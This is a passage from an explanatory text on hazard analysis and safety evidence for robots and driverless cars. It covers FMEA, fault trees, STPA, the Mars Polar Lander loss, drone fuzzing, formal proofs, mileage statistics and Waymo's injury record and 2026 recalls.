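SafeGate has six stages, one of which depends on a language model, so it makes the robot's software more complex. It can still make the robot's job simpler by blocking tasks that the rest of the software would otherwise have to handle safely. For a robot with only a few jobs, a fixed list of permitted tasks would do the same with much less code.

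## Finding hazards by analysing the design

SafeGate lists the hazards of a task just before the robot starts it. Engineers can also look for hazards much earlier, using hazard analysis, while the robot exists only as drawings and requirements and changes cost little. Each of the main methods starts with either the robot's parts, an accident, or the commands that one part gives another.

A hypothetical robot fetches things for someone in a wheelchair. It has a wheeled base and an arm with a gripper. When it holds out a 1-kilogram bottle of water, a sensor in its wrist measures any sideways pull. If the pull exceeds 1.5 newtons, the software treats this as a sign that the person has taken hold of the bottle, and opens the gripper.

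### Working up from parts or back from an accident

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with individual components. Engineers write down how each one could fail, what might cause the failure and what the effect would be. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) explains that an effect at one level becomes a failure at the next level up. If the gripper's motor controller fails, the gripper may open, and the arm then drops the bottle on the person's foot.

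Engineers often rank the failures by a risk priority number:

severity × probability × difficulty of detection

If each factor runs from 1 to 5, their product lies between 1 and 125. A gripper failure that scores 4, 2 and 3 gets 24. The ranking is crude, because a rare fault that could kill someone (5 × 1 × 2) gets the same 10 points as a common fault that does no damage (1 × 5 × 2). Analysts can also get the scales wrong. Sulaman and colleagues printed a version in which a 5 for detection means that existing checks will very probably catch the cause. Multiplying by that number would rank faults lower the harder they are to detect, so engineers normally reverse the scale.

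FMEA also considers only one cause at a time. Fault tree analysis makes up for this by starting from the accident. Engineers choose an event, such as the bottle falling on the person, and keep asking what could cause it. They join causes with "or" if any one is enough, and with "and" if several must occur together.

Suppose the robot also has a camera, and the gripper opens only if the wrist sensor detects a pull and the camera software detects a hand on the bottle. If the sensor is wrong in 1 handover in 1,000 and the camera software in 1 in 100, both will be wrong in 1 handover in 100,000 if the errors are independent.

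They may not be. If the base brakes at 2 metres per second squared while the arm is holding out the bottle, the bottle pulls on the wrist with a force of 1 × 2 = 2 newtons, which is above the threshold. The same jolt may blur the camera image. If the base brakes during 1 handover in 500, and the blur causes an error in the camera software in a tenth of those cases, the robot will drop the bottle in 1 handover in 5,000, which is twenty times the earlier estimate.

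A fault tree can include braking as a shared cause, but only if the analyst thinks of it. An FMEA is less likely to find it, because an FMEA starts from component failures, and the brakes, the sensor and the gripper are all working.

### The loss of Mars Polar Lander

A similar misreading probably destroyed NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and was never heard from again. It sent no data during its descent, so investigators could not rule out every other explanation. But the *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), from JPL, which managed the mission, concludes that the engines very probably shut down too early.

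Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The software read each sensor 100 times a second and recorded a touchdown after two positive readings in a row.

The legs unfolded at a height of about 1,500 metres, and the jolt could set off a sensor for a few hundredths of a second. A false signal always covered two readings if it lasted 20 milliseconds or more, had a 60% chance of doing so at 16 milliseconds, and never did so below 10 milliseconds. After the loss, engineers twice unfolded the legs of a sister craft in a cold vacuum chamber. Both times, at least one leg gave a signal of 25 milliseconds or more.

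The software did not act on a touchdown until the lander was 40 metres above the ground, but it stored the false one for about a minute. At 40 metres it checked whether any sensor was stuck on. The false signals had ended by then, so the sensors passed the check and the software shut down the engines. The lander was descending at 13 metres per second. With Martian gravity at about 3.7 metres per second squared, it would have hit the ground at

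√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 metres per second

or about 80 km/h.

This shows what FMEA can miss. A sensor stuck in the "on" position is a typical failure mode. Engineers had tested for it, and the software correctly ignored the stuck sensor. A brief signal from a healthy sensor, however, is not a sensor failure. Engineers had seen such signals in a leg test on 16 June 1997, but reviewers did not consider them when they checked the touchdown code two weeks later. The engineer responsible for the sensors was not at the review.

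The case is weaker evidence against fault trees, which seem to have worked whenever somebody checked the code. After NASA lost another Mars probe in September 1999, a team of more than 50 senior experts built a fault tree for the landing that included a premature touchdown signal. The team accepted the contractor's description of how the software worked and how it had been tested, and saw no cause for concern. Its final report is dated two days before the landing. After the lander was lost, investigators used a fault tree to check the code and found another mistake, which could have stopped the lander from switching to its backup radio receiver.

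The engineers had required that the software not use the touchdown data until the lander was close to the ground, which should have prevented the loss. But this requirement was missing from the more detailed specification that the programmers worked from, so nobody tested it. A test in June 1998, which unfolded the legs with the touchdown software running, might still have exposed the problem if the sensors had been wired correctly. Technicians corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test.

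### STPA in four steps

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) largely to address accidents in which every part works. Analysts treat safety as a problem of control and look for commands that would be dangerous in some situation, even if nothing has broken. Leveson and John Thomas's 2018 handbook divides the analysis into four steps, which the bottle-carrying robot can illustrate.

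Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, which here are injury to the person and damage to property. They then list the hazards, the states of the system that can lead to those losses:

- Unsupported object: the robot lets go of something that nobody is holding.
- Harmful contact: the base or arm pushes against the person too hard.
- Withheld object: the robot keeps its grip while the person tries to take the object, and might pull them out of the wheelchair.

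Starting with losses helps with what Rushby called unanticipated requirements, because analysts have to decide what must never happen before they discuss any component.

The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands each part and what information comes back. For this robot it fits in a table:

| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
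| Person | Software | Fetch, stop | Spoken messages, sight of the robot |
| Software | Base | Drive, halt | Wheel speed |
| Software | Arm | Extend, hold still, retract | Joint angles |
| Software | Gripper | Close, open | Forces at the wrist, camera image |

The software also keeps a record of the current situation, such as whether the base has stopped and whether the person is holding the bottle. Analysts call this record the process model. If the record is wrong, a command that would otherwise be right can be dangerous.

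In the third step, analysts go through the commands and ask when each would be unsafe. There are four possibilities. The controller may fail to give a command that is needed, or give one that causes a hazard. It may give the command too early, too late or in the wrong order. Or it may stop the command too soon or continue it for too long. Nine commands and four possibilities make 36 questions, and some have several answers. Six of them are:

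| Kind | Unsafe control action | Hazard | Safety requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The software does not open the gripper when the person has taken the bottle | Withheld object | Open the gripper within 0.5 seconds of the person taking the bottle's weight |
| Given | The software opens the gripper when nobody is supporting the bottle | Unsupported object | Keep the gripper closed until the person supports the bottle |
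| Too early | The software extends the arm before the base has stopped | Harmful contact | Extend the arm only after the base has stood still for 0.5 seconds |
| Too late | The software halts the base after it has reached the person's feet | Harmful contact | Halt the base at least 0.4 metres from the person |
| Stopped too soon | The software stops closing the gripper before the grip is firm | Unsupported object | Lift an object only after the grip has held for 1 second |
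| Continued too long | The software keeps extending the arm after it has touched the person | Harmful contact | Stop the arm within 0.1 seconds of unexpected contact |

The last step is to work out how each unsafe action could happen. The software might open the gripper too soon because the base has braked and the sensor reading looks like a person's pull. It might be using a camera image from half a second ago, showing a hand that the person has since moved away. The gripper can also open without any command from the software, for example if the emergency stop cuts its power. This step therefore covers many of the component failures that an FMEA would list.

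Each scenario leads to a more precise requirement. For the braking problem, the requirement should say that the software must ignore any pull while the base is moving and discard any pull it detected before the base stopped. If the software instead stored the pull and acted on it once the base had stopped, it would repeat the error in Mars Polar Lander's software.

Measuring the downward load on the wrist instead might be better still. The bottle weighs about 10 newtons, and most of this load leaves the wrist when the person lifts it. The software could open the gripper when the load has stayed below 2 newtons for 0.2 seconds. Braking on a level floor would have little effect on this measurement because it pulls the bottle sideways.

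### Does STPA find more than the older methods?

Supporters of STPA expect it to find hazards that FMEA misses. Sulaman and colleagues tested this most directly by applying both methods to the same car system, which warns the driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. Their STPA identified 14 inadequate control commands in its first stage, and they judged the effort it took to be moderate. The FMEA they carried out later gave similar results.

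One likely reason is that they used a broad form of FMEA that covered software as well as hardware. They looked beyond broken parts to causes such as faulty interfaces, poor signalling between hardware and software, and missed deadlines. The result is good evidence that a careful FMEA can compete with STPA on a fairly simple system, but it does not show that an FMEA limited to component failures would do as well.

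Other comparisons favour STPA. In *Application and comparison of STPA and functional safety analysis in ACC system*, Xia, Xi and colleagues (2022) found that, for adaptive cruise control, both STPA and conventional methods produced requirements for avoiding component failures, but STPA also covered interactions between components and mistaken human decisions. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* compares STPA with functional hazard analysis, in which engineers ask what would happen if each function of the system failed. It also concludes that STPA is the better choice for systems made up of several interacting, software-intensive parts.

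None of these comparisons measures how many accidents a method prevents. Counting hazards is a poor substitute, because one analyst may list "the arm hits the person" once while another lists it separately for the head, the chest and the hand. STPA's wider coverage is still an advantage for robots, because their commands depend so much on what people and other components are doing at the time.

### A robot that holds patients still

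*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analyses MammoBot, a prototype robot with two arms intended to support women who cannot hold the positions that a breast X-ray requires. Staff cannot hold these patients in place because of the radiation. MammoBot has to keep hold of the patient, so it cannot rely on keeping its distance or stopping on contact to reduce risk, as robots that work near people often can. The patient may also be anxious or in pain, and is unlikely to have encountered such a robot before.

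With help from clinical staff, roboticists and people with limited mobility, the researchers first mapped the procedure in eight stages, from starting the system to releasing the patient. They then analysed each stage using SHARD, a method that prompts analysts with five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value. For the stage in which the arms move, they used "early" to identify the danger that motion might begin before the patient was ready, and "value" to identify the danger of motion at the wrong speed or angle.

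They used STPA only for people's actions, and identified 35 that could be unsafe. For example, a radiographer might trigger the X-ray before the patient's posture was stable, or a patient might move away before the arms had returned to a safe position. They rated 19 of these actions as high hazards. They also described seven common errors that could occur at several stages, such as misreading a status indicator or trusting the automation too much.

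As a result, they changed all 19 of the robot's original requirements and added eight:

| Method behind the change | Requirements changed | Requirements added |
|---|---|---|
| SHARD alone | 10 | 3 |
| STPA alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both | 5 | 2 |

The researchers gave the two methods different jobs, so SHARD's larger share does not make it the better method. But the changes look useful. Originally, the robot had to respond to the radiographer within a second. In the new requirements, this limit applies only once the system and the patient are ready and the robot has a valid reading of the patient's posture. Requests to stop must go through a separate high-priority channel that works whatever is on the operator's screen.

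Stefanakos and colleagues conclude that many of the hazards come from bad timing and misunderstandings rather than component failures. This is partly because their STPA covered only human actions, so it could identify only hazards arising from those actions. However, they also found many timing problems using SHARD, so the STPA's limited scope does not fully explain the result.

The new requirements may also conflict with one another. One requires the robot to move to a posture with low force and low stiffness after a fault or an interruption, before anyone intervenes. But the SHARD analysis rates releasing a patient who is still relying on the robot's arms as a high hazard. A minor fault could therefore make the patient fall, unless the low-force posture still supports her. Analysts need to check the finished list of requirements for interactions, as they would a list of features.

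The researchers based all of this on a model of the procedure and on expert opinion. They present the requirements as a starting point for tests and have not yet shown that the requirements make patients safer.

### Getting the results into the code

Mars Polar Lander's engineers failed to carry an important requirement from one document to the next. In *Using Behavior Trees in Risk Assessment*, Ghzouli, Hanna and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid such omissions by attaching the results of an FMEA to a model that programmers use to build a robot's software.

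A behaviour tree is a diagram of a task that a computer can also run. The ends of its branches are actions, such as "pick", and conditions, such as "is the right gripper attached?". The points where branches meet control the order in which these run. One kind of point, a sequence, runs its actions one after another and fails if any of them fails. Another kind, a selector, tries alternatives until one succeeds. The bottle robot's tree might contain the sequence "drive to person, extend arm, wait for person to take bottle, open gripper", with "retract arm and ask again" as the alternative if the wait fails.

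The researchers worked with a robot arm that collects parts for an assembly line in an area it shares with people. For each action in the tree, analysts write down what could go wrong, how the robot can detect it and how it should respond. For "pick", the arm might fail to pick up an item or might drop it. A force sensor can detect both, and after a set number of attempts the robot should stop and notify the operator. The analysts enter this information in the tree, where the programmer sees it while writing the code for that action.

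Five practitioners from four companies tried the method in one-hour sessions. All of them found the tree helpful for getting to know the task, although two who already knew the robot used it less and thought it too simple. The tree may have narrowed two others' search for risks, and the researchers had to remind them that they could add to it. Three of the five left out some information at first when they copied their results into the tree. The method is meant to prevent such omissions, so the researchers want to automate the copying.

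Ghzouli and colleagues did not compare the risks people found with and without a tree, so their study supports the method much more as a way of passing on results than as a way of finding hazards. In their own example, they list a delay to the process as the only effect of dropping an item, even though the item could land on somebody's foot. The tidy format did not prevent this omission because the question they asked was too narrow.

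### What the analysts leave out

The bottle robot's improved rule opens the gripper when the load on the wrist falls below 2 newtons. If the robot lowers the bottle a little too far and one edge rests on the wheelchair's tray, the tray takes the weight and the load on the wrist falls. The gripper then opens, and the bottle topples into the person's lap. The control structure doesn't include the tray, so none of the 36 questions prompts the analysts to consider it, though someone who uses a wheelchair would probably have mentioned it.

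The most serious limit of STPA, which the older methods share, is that it depends on what the analysts know. The experts who drew the fault tree for Mars Polar Lander had already thought of "the software shuts off the engines before touchdown", which analysts using STPA would also have written down almost immediately. To explain how it could happen, analysts using either method needed to know that unfolding the legs could set off the sensors. The people who had run the leg test could have told them. Who takes part in the analysis probably matters at least as much as which method they use.

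STPA also gives no probabilities. A list of 35 unsafe actions does not show how often each one is likely to happen, and the MammoBot team had to rely on broad ratings from "annoyance" to "high". Defenders of STPA can reply that numbers for software mistakes are often guesswork. Engineers can estimate from tests how often a sensor will stick. But the error in the lander's touchdown code was there from the start and was bound to take effect whenever a false signal lasted long enough, so a fault tree that gave "software error" a precise chance, such as one in a million, would have been useless.

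The reply is good, but it gives engineers no way to decide which hazards to tackle first or when to stop. It makes sense to use STPA to find the dangerous commands, and a fault tree to estimate the risk from hardware faults for which test data exist. Engineers can then use both sets of results in a safety case.

Language models could do some of the routine work, such as asking the four questions about every command and drafting the answers. SafeGate's language model was good at listing hazards, but most people would recognise many of the hazards in its tests, so the tests give little evidence of how well it would find hazards that depend on an obscure fact about one machine.

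An AI model given every test report on a project might identify such a fact more reliably than a reviewer who had never seen the relevant report. One way to test this would be to give a model a lander's leg-test results and touchdown code and ask what could go wrong. Mars Polar Lander would be a poor choice because the model's training data probably includes accounts of the accident.

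## What testing, proof and driving records can show

A hazard analysis contains only what the analysts know or can imagine. Testing the robot, or a simulation of it, can expose behaviour that nobody imagined, but only if the test includes the conditions that cause the behaviour and somebody recognises the result as wrong.

### Eleven thousand simulated flights

Fuzzing means testing software automatically with many varied inputs. Many fuzzers feed a program odd data and wait for it to crash. They can miss a failure in which a drone does not respond to its pilot but no software crashes. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuzzer that varies the events of a flight instead.

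Researchers tested Drone Response, software their own group had developed for search-and-rescue drones. It tracks the stage of the mission, such as taking off or flying to a waypoint. It runs on top of PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot with its own flight modes, and a human pilot can change the mode by remote control. The drone's next action can depend on all three and on the order in which they act.

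In each test, the fuzzer waited until a simulated drone reached a chosen stage and mode, then sent a command after a random delay. It could also add disturbances such as noise in the satellite positioning. A decision tree written by the researchers classed the flight as a pass, a failure, or invalid if the drone never reached the chosen stage and mode.

The tests took 248 hours, and 77 of the 11,160 flights failed. The researchers grouped similar failures into 11 distinct cases. Eight were real faults, and three were false alarms caused by a gap in the decision tree.

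One of the faults depended on timing. If the pilot tried to take control in the first second of take-off, the drone always ignored the command. Between one and five seconds it ignored 65% of the commands, and after five seconds it obeyed them all. PX4 begins a take-off in one mode and then changes to another, and the drone accepted the pilot's command only after the change. The team had not known this. A tester who always waited six seconds would have missed the fault.

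The researchers ran the fuzzer on a January 2024 version of the software, so they could check which of the eight faults the developers had found on their own in the following 18 months. The developers had found only one, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights. The comparison relied on written records and the lead architect's memory, so it could have missed a fault that disappeared as a side effect of another change.

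Another of the eight was a missing requirement. During take-off, the drone ignored an order to return to its launch point, and the team later decided that it should respond to such an order by landing. The test exposed the omission only because the decision tree counted an ignored command as a failure.

### Where simulators mislead

Chambers and colleagues then tried to reproduce six of the eight faults on a real six-rotor drone, and four recurred. In one of these, the drone switched rapidly between landing and continuing its mission, and the pilot had to intervene to prevent a crash. In the other two tests, the real drone obeyed commands that the simulated one had ignored. Both tests involved a geofence, a virtual boundary that a drone is not supposed to cross, and the researchers blamed the difference on the simulator's poor imitation of it.

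Those two errors only wasted some time. It would be worse if a simulated flight passed and the real one failed, but the researchers could hardly have detected this, because they repeated only failed flights outdoors, and none of the thousands that passed. They did notice that real drones often triggered the geofence earlier than expected.

Simulators leave out some physical effects altogether. In *Mission (Im)Possible*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to look for logic flaws in the open-source autopilots PX4 and ArduPilot. The agents read the code, proposed flaws, wrote a test for each one and ran it in a simulator. They proposed 428 flaws, but the system set aside 235 because the simulator could not show the result, such as whether a winch had released its load. The researchers checked the results for the other 193 by hand and confirmed 105 distinct flaws. If the 235 proposals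 set aside were right equally often, they would include more than 120 further flaws that this simulator could not confirm.

One confirmed flaw in the drone autopilot PX4 involves no-fly zones. PX4 checks a mission against these zones before it lets the mission run. If the operator later adds a zone across the route, perhaps because of a temporary hazard, PX4 accepts it but does not reliably check the mission again, so the drone may fly through the new zone.

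A long list of repaired bugs is poor evidence that few remain. *PGFuzz* (2021) reports that a fuzzer looking for violations of 56 written policies found 156 previously unknown bugs in PX4, ArduPilot and a third autopilot. Five years later, Liang and colleagues still found 105 flaws in two of the same programs, using a method that doesn't need a list of policies. Some of these flaws may be new, but others were probably of a kind that the older fuzzer could not detect.

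Fuzzing also does not show how often a robot would fail in real use. It often concentrates on situations where trouble is likely, as did the 2018 search for feature interactions in self-driving cars, so 77 failures in 11,160 flights does not mean that 0.7% of real missions would fail. Kuhn found that nearly every known failure depends on six or fewer conditions. This helps testers choose which combinations to try, but only among conditions they have thought to vary.

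### What a proof covers

A formal proof can cover every possible flight, whereas a fuzzer can simulate only some of them. Engineers describe the software and a required property mathematically, then show that the property follows from the description, usually with a program that checks each step.

The warehouse robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so from a speed of v it needs v² ÷ 4 metres to stop. Let d be its distance from a person standing in its path. The property to prove, P, is that the robot always has room to stop:

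d ≥ v² ÷ 4

Suppose that the controller chooses a speed every tenth of a second and, to keep the example short, that the robot reaches a chosen speed instantly. The controller may choose a speed w only if

d − 0.1w ≥ w² ÷ 4

and must otherwise brake fully. The proof goes as follows:

- At the start, the robot is standing still and needs no distance to stop, so P holds.
- If the controller chooses speed w, the robot moves 0.1w metres closer. The rule has already checked that the remaining distance is at least w² ÷ 4, so P still holds.
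- If the robot brakes, every metre it travels uses up a metre of the available distance and also reduces the distance it still needs by a metre. If P held before, it holds afterwards.

P therefore holds after any number of steps, from any starting distance. A million tests could have missed a bad combination of speed and distance, but the proof covers every combination.

The proof relies on its assumptions, including that full braking is always available. This is false when the robot has a heavy box raised. Rushby points out that engineers always verify a simplified version of the machine, so they remain ignorant of whatever the simplification left out. He leaves that doubt to the safety case, which he keeps separate from the proof.

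A proof of P also doesn't show whether a robot meets requirements that nobody stated. The warehouse robot satisfies P while it blocks a fire exit, and it would satisfy P if it never moved.

Proofs about whole robots are also hard to produce. Chambers and colleagues consider formal verification practical only for well-defined components, not for an entire drone whose software keeps changing. Rushby likewise thought the methods for combining proofs about small parts did not scale up. He suggested first building and verifying the defences between components, such as partitions and monitors, so that proofs about the components could be combined more safely. This seems a sensible place to start, because a partition has a single function and rarely needs to change. AI may make proofs much easier to write, but a proof that software meets its stated requirements would still not reveal a missing one.

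### How many miles without a failure?

Engineers can also ignore the software's internal workings and count how often the robot fails. Suppose that failures happen independently at an average rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is

e^(−rn)

When rn is 3, this chance is about 5%. If a robot has driven n miles without a failure, we can therefore be 95% confident that its failure rate is no higher than

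3 ÷ n

A million miles without an injury, for example, is compatible with a true rate of up to three injuries per million miles.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, its maker would need

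3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years. If one person died along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA had made a more general argument about software on which lives depend, such as an airliner's flight controls. Such software is often expected to fail catastrophically no more than once in a billion hours. By the same rule, showing this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340 years with a thousand copies running continuously.

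Butler and Finelli argued that installing several separately written versions of the software and multiplying their failure rates is a valid shortcut only if the versions fail independently. Proving that independence by experiment, they said, would take an equally impractical amount of testing. They claimed only that nobody could establish such high reliability by testing, not that software could never achieve it.

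### A thousand rare surprises

These calculations treat all failures alike. In practice, a robot can fail in many ways its makers did not expect, each rare. Suppose a self-driving car has 1,000 kinds of unexpected failure, and each occurs on average once in 10 million miles. Together they occur on average once every 10,000 miles.

In a million test miles, the chance of meeting any particular kind is

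1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

The testers will see about 100 surprises of about 95 kinds. If the engineers fix all 95 perfectly, 905 kinds remain, and the testers will still see about 90 surprises in the next million miles, a drop of less than 10%. To cut the rate by 90%, they would have to drive about 23 million miles and fix everything they found.

The test results give some warning of this, because about 90 of the 95 kinds of surprise will have appeared exactly once. When almost every surprise is new, many other kinds must remain unseen. The number of kinds seen once is a good estimate of how many surprises the unseen kinds will cause over another equal distance, here about 90. The statistician I. J. Good published this method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

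In practice, some surprises are more common than others. Testers find the common ones first, so early repairs usually help much more than in this example, and later repairs help less.

### Why an update weakens earlier evidence

The 3 ÷ n rule assumes that the same software drove all n miles. A fleet might drive 2 million miles a week, receive an update every four weeks and have gone 100 million miles without a serious failure. If the updates made no difference to the failure rate, we could be 95% confident that serious failures happen at most once in 33 million miles. If each update changed the software so much that earlier miles were no longer evidence of its safety, only the current version's miles would count. After four weeks, that version would have driven 8 million miles, and we could be 95% confident only that serious failures happen at most once in 2.7 million miles.

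Driving records from before a software update usually remain partly valid, because most updates leave most of the code unchanged. How much of the old evidence still applies depends on what the update could affect, which can be hard to determine when features interact or when engineers have retrained a neural network. A company that wants to count miles driven on the old version therefore needs to test the new one and explain why the rest of the car's behaviour should be unchanged.

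Waymo's published safety record combines the miles driven by all its software versions. The company says that splitting them by version would leave too little data for each, and that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown. The combined record is a fair way to estimate the cars' average effect on safety over several years, but it is much weaker evidence about a recent release. Waymo says it relies instead on tests and a safety case for each new release.

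### Waymo's injury record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around five American cities. According to Waymo's own analysis, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 183 instead of 1,024. The count includes crashes that hurt people outside the car and crashes that were somebody else's fault.

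The improvement was largest at intersections, with 15 injury crashes between vehicles against an expected 404. It was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169.

Waymo has an interest in these figures, but it uses crash reports that it must file with the federal government, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. It adjusted the figures for human drivers because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

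Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports a more serious objection, that the average human driver may be distracted or in an old car, so the comparison might mainly show the benefit of automatic emergency braking. A study of insurance claims partly answers this, though Waymo collaborated on that study too. According to Waymo, its cars had 90% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than human-driven cars built between 2018 and 2021.

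The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and finds 81% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers. For all crashes serious enough to report to the police, the reduction was 68%. It ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, except in Austin, where the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers but there was little data. The researchers had to judge which crashes an ordinary person would have reported, and they relied on Waymo for the mileage. Even so, two analyses with different methods agree closely on injuries, which makes a large reduction on city streets hard to doubt.

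Crash counts can mislead when they don't account for mileage. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) notes that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added vehicles, but the newspaper analysed federal data and found that the crash rate per mile was falling.

The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. At Kalra and Paddock's rate, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over 271 million miles, which is too few for a reliable comparison. Waymo does not publish a comparison for deaths alone. It reports them together with serious injuries, and its percentages imply 3 such crashes, compared with an expected 58.

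Waymo has also simulated fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are useful for testing whether the software avoids human mistakes, but human crashes include no examples of mistakes that only a robot would make.

Software may not be the main cause of the worst crashes. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes, from a period when the fleet had driven under 100 million miles. The crash that was most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off.

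### The recalls and the freeway ban

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio, Texas, on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. International Business Times UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) reports that the software recognised the water and slowed the car but did not stop it. Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, and regulators estimated that all of them had the defect, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026).

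Freeway construction zones were harder to handle. Waymo paused its freeway rides in May. In June it recalled 3,871 vehicles after at least 13 incidents in which a car drove onto a closed freeway, as Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) reports. The cars returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

The problem recurred on 5 November, when three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction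 zone incidents* adds that the November incidents happened despite corrective action Waymo had taken after May. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in other states as well.

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. One concerned 11 occasions when a car entered a closed freeway lane, none of which led to a collision. According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, eight happened between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo then restricted where its cars could drive, and the other three happened on 9 November.

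The other recall followed a collision in May. A car had correctly stopped for a police officer directing traffic. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, and when the intersection cleared, the car drove on without permission and hit another vehicle. The software had not retained the officer's command while the officer was out of sight. Uber's software had a similar flaw in 2018, when it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions.

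Another repair may have failed. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that federal regulators are investigating a software update from late 2025 that was supposed to stop the cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the update. Engineers should therefore not assume, as in the example of 1,000 surprises, that a fault is fixed once it is found.

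Zoox, a driverless taxi company owned by Amazon, recalled all its vehicles in July 2026. On 20 June, one had driven through heavy smoke into the scene of a fire, which nobody had marked off with cones. It braked hard and tried to steer away, and an employee had to guide it out remotely. According to the federal recall report, quoted by SFist, the software "may fail to detect heavy smoke". Unlike Waymo, Zoox does not publish its mileage, so nobody outside the company can calculate its crash rate per mile.

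### How a good record can coexist with new failures

The favourable and unfavourable findings come from different people and measure different things:

| Finding | Who produced it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 82% fewer injury crashes | Waymo | 271.3 million miles to June 2026, compared on surface streets only |
| 81% fewer injury crashes | IIHS, using Waymo's mileage | About 50 million miles, 2021 to 2024 |
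| 11 entries into closed freeway lanes | Waymo, in a recall filing | 1 October to 9 November 2026 |
| "Imminent hazard" on freeways | California DMV | A judgement based on repeated incidents, with no rate |

These findings are consistent with one another. The closed-lane incidents injured nobody, so a count of injury crashes would not include them. The comparison also leaves out freeways, because Waymo has not yet driven enough miles on them.

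A dangerous new behaviour could leave the average crash rate almost unchanged. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. If the cars began to do something new once every million miles, and it caused an injury crash one time in 50, their rate would rise to 0.69 and the reduction would still round to 82%. Over 271 million miles, the behaviour would occur 271 times and cause about five injury crashes.

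According to Infobae, the Carnegie Mellon engineer Phil Koopman argues that overall safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases. He is right that an average can hide such cases, and it can also hide how failures cluster, as when a power cut stopped many of Waymo's cars in San Francisco on the same evening. But a list of incidents is at least as misleading by itself, because it leaves out the crashes the cars avoided.

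A large fleet should encounter most moderately rare unexpected behaviours quickly. Waymo's total mileage grew by 50 million miles between its last two reports. A behaviour that occurs on average once every 10 million miles has a 99% chance of appearing over that distance. Any that are still unknown must be rarer or depend on conditions that the cars have seldom met.

Several of the 2026 failures fit the latter explanation. San Antonio is not one of the five areas in Waymo's comparison, and the company had opened freeway rides to the public only in 2025. A good record on the streets of Phoenix was not strong evidence of how the cars would perform in San Antonio or on freeways. None of the five areas gets much snow, so the record is also a poor guide to how the cars will perform in winter in Denver, where Waymo now carries passengers.

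## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Analysis and testing always leave some risk, and somebody has to judge whether other people should bear it. Waymo, for example, began carrying passengers in Denver before its cars had a long driverless record in snow. The maker of any new robot faces a similar decision.

### Five factors

Lin and colleagues list five main factors that make a risk more or less acceptable:

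| Factor | Question |
|---|---|
| Consent | Do the people at risk accept it voluntarily? |
| Informed consent | Do they understand what they are accepting? |
| Affected population | Are they especially vulnerable, or people whose role does not involve danger? |
| Seriousness | How bad could the harm be? |
| Probability | How likely is it? |

Consent affects how people judge a risk. They find second-hand smoke more objectionable than smoking, even though it is less dangerous, because passive smokers did not choose it. By the same reasoning, a robot that endangers its buyer is easier to justify than one that poses an equal danger to passers-by. A patient can refuse to let MammoBot hold her, but the pedestrian whom the Cruise car dragged had no say in whether the car was on the road.

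For military robots, Lin and colleagues conclude that informed consent is not required. Soldiers have no general right to safety from their own side's weapons, and the laws of war do not entitle enemies or civilians to know exactly what risks they face. The affected-population factor protects civilians instead, by requiring a robot to be no more dangerous to them than human soldiers are. This argument depends on the special rules of war, so it does not justify a hospital or a taxi company in keeping people uninformed.

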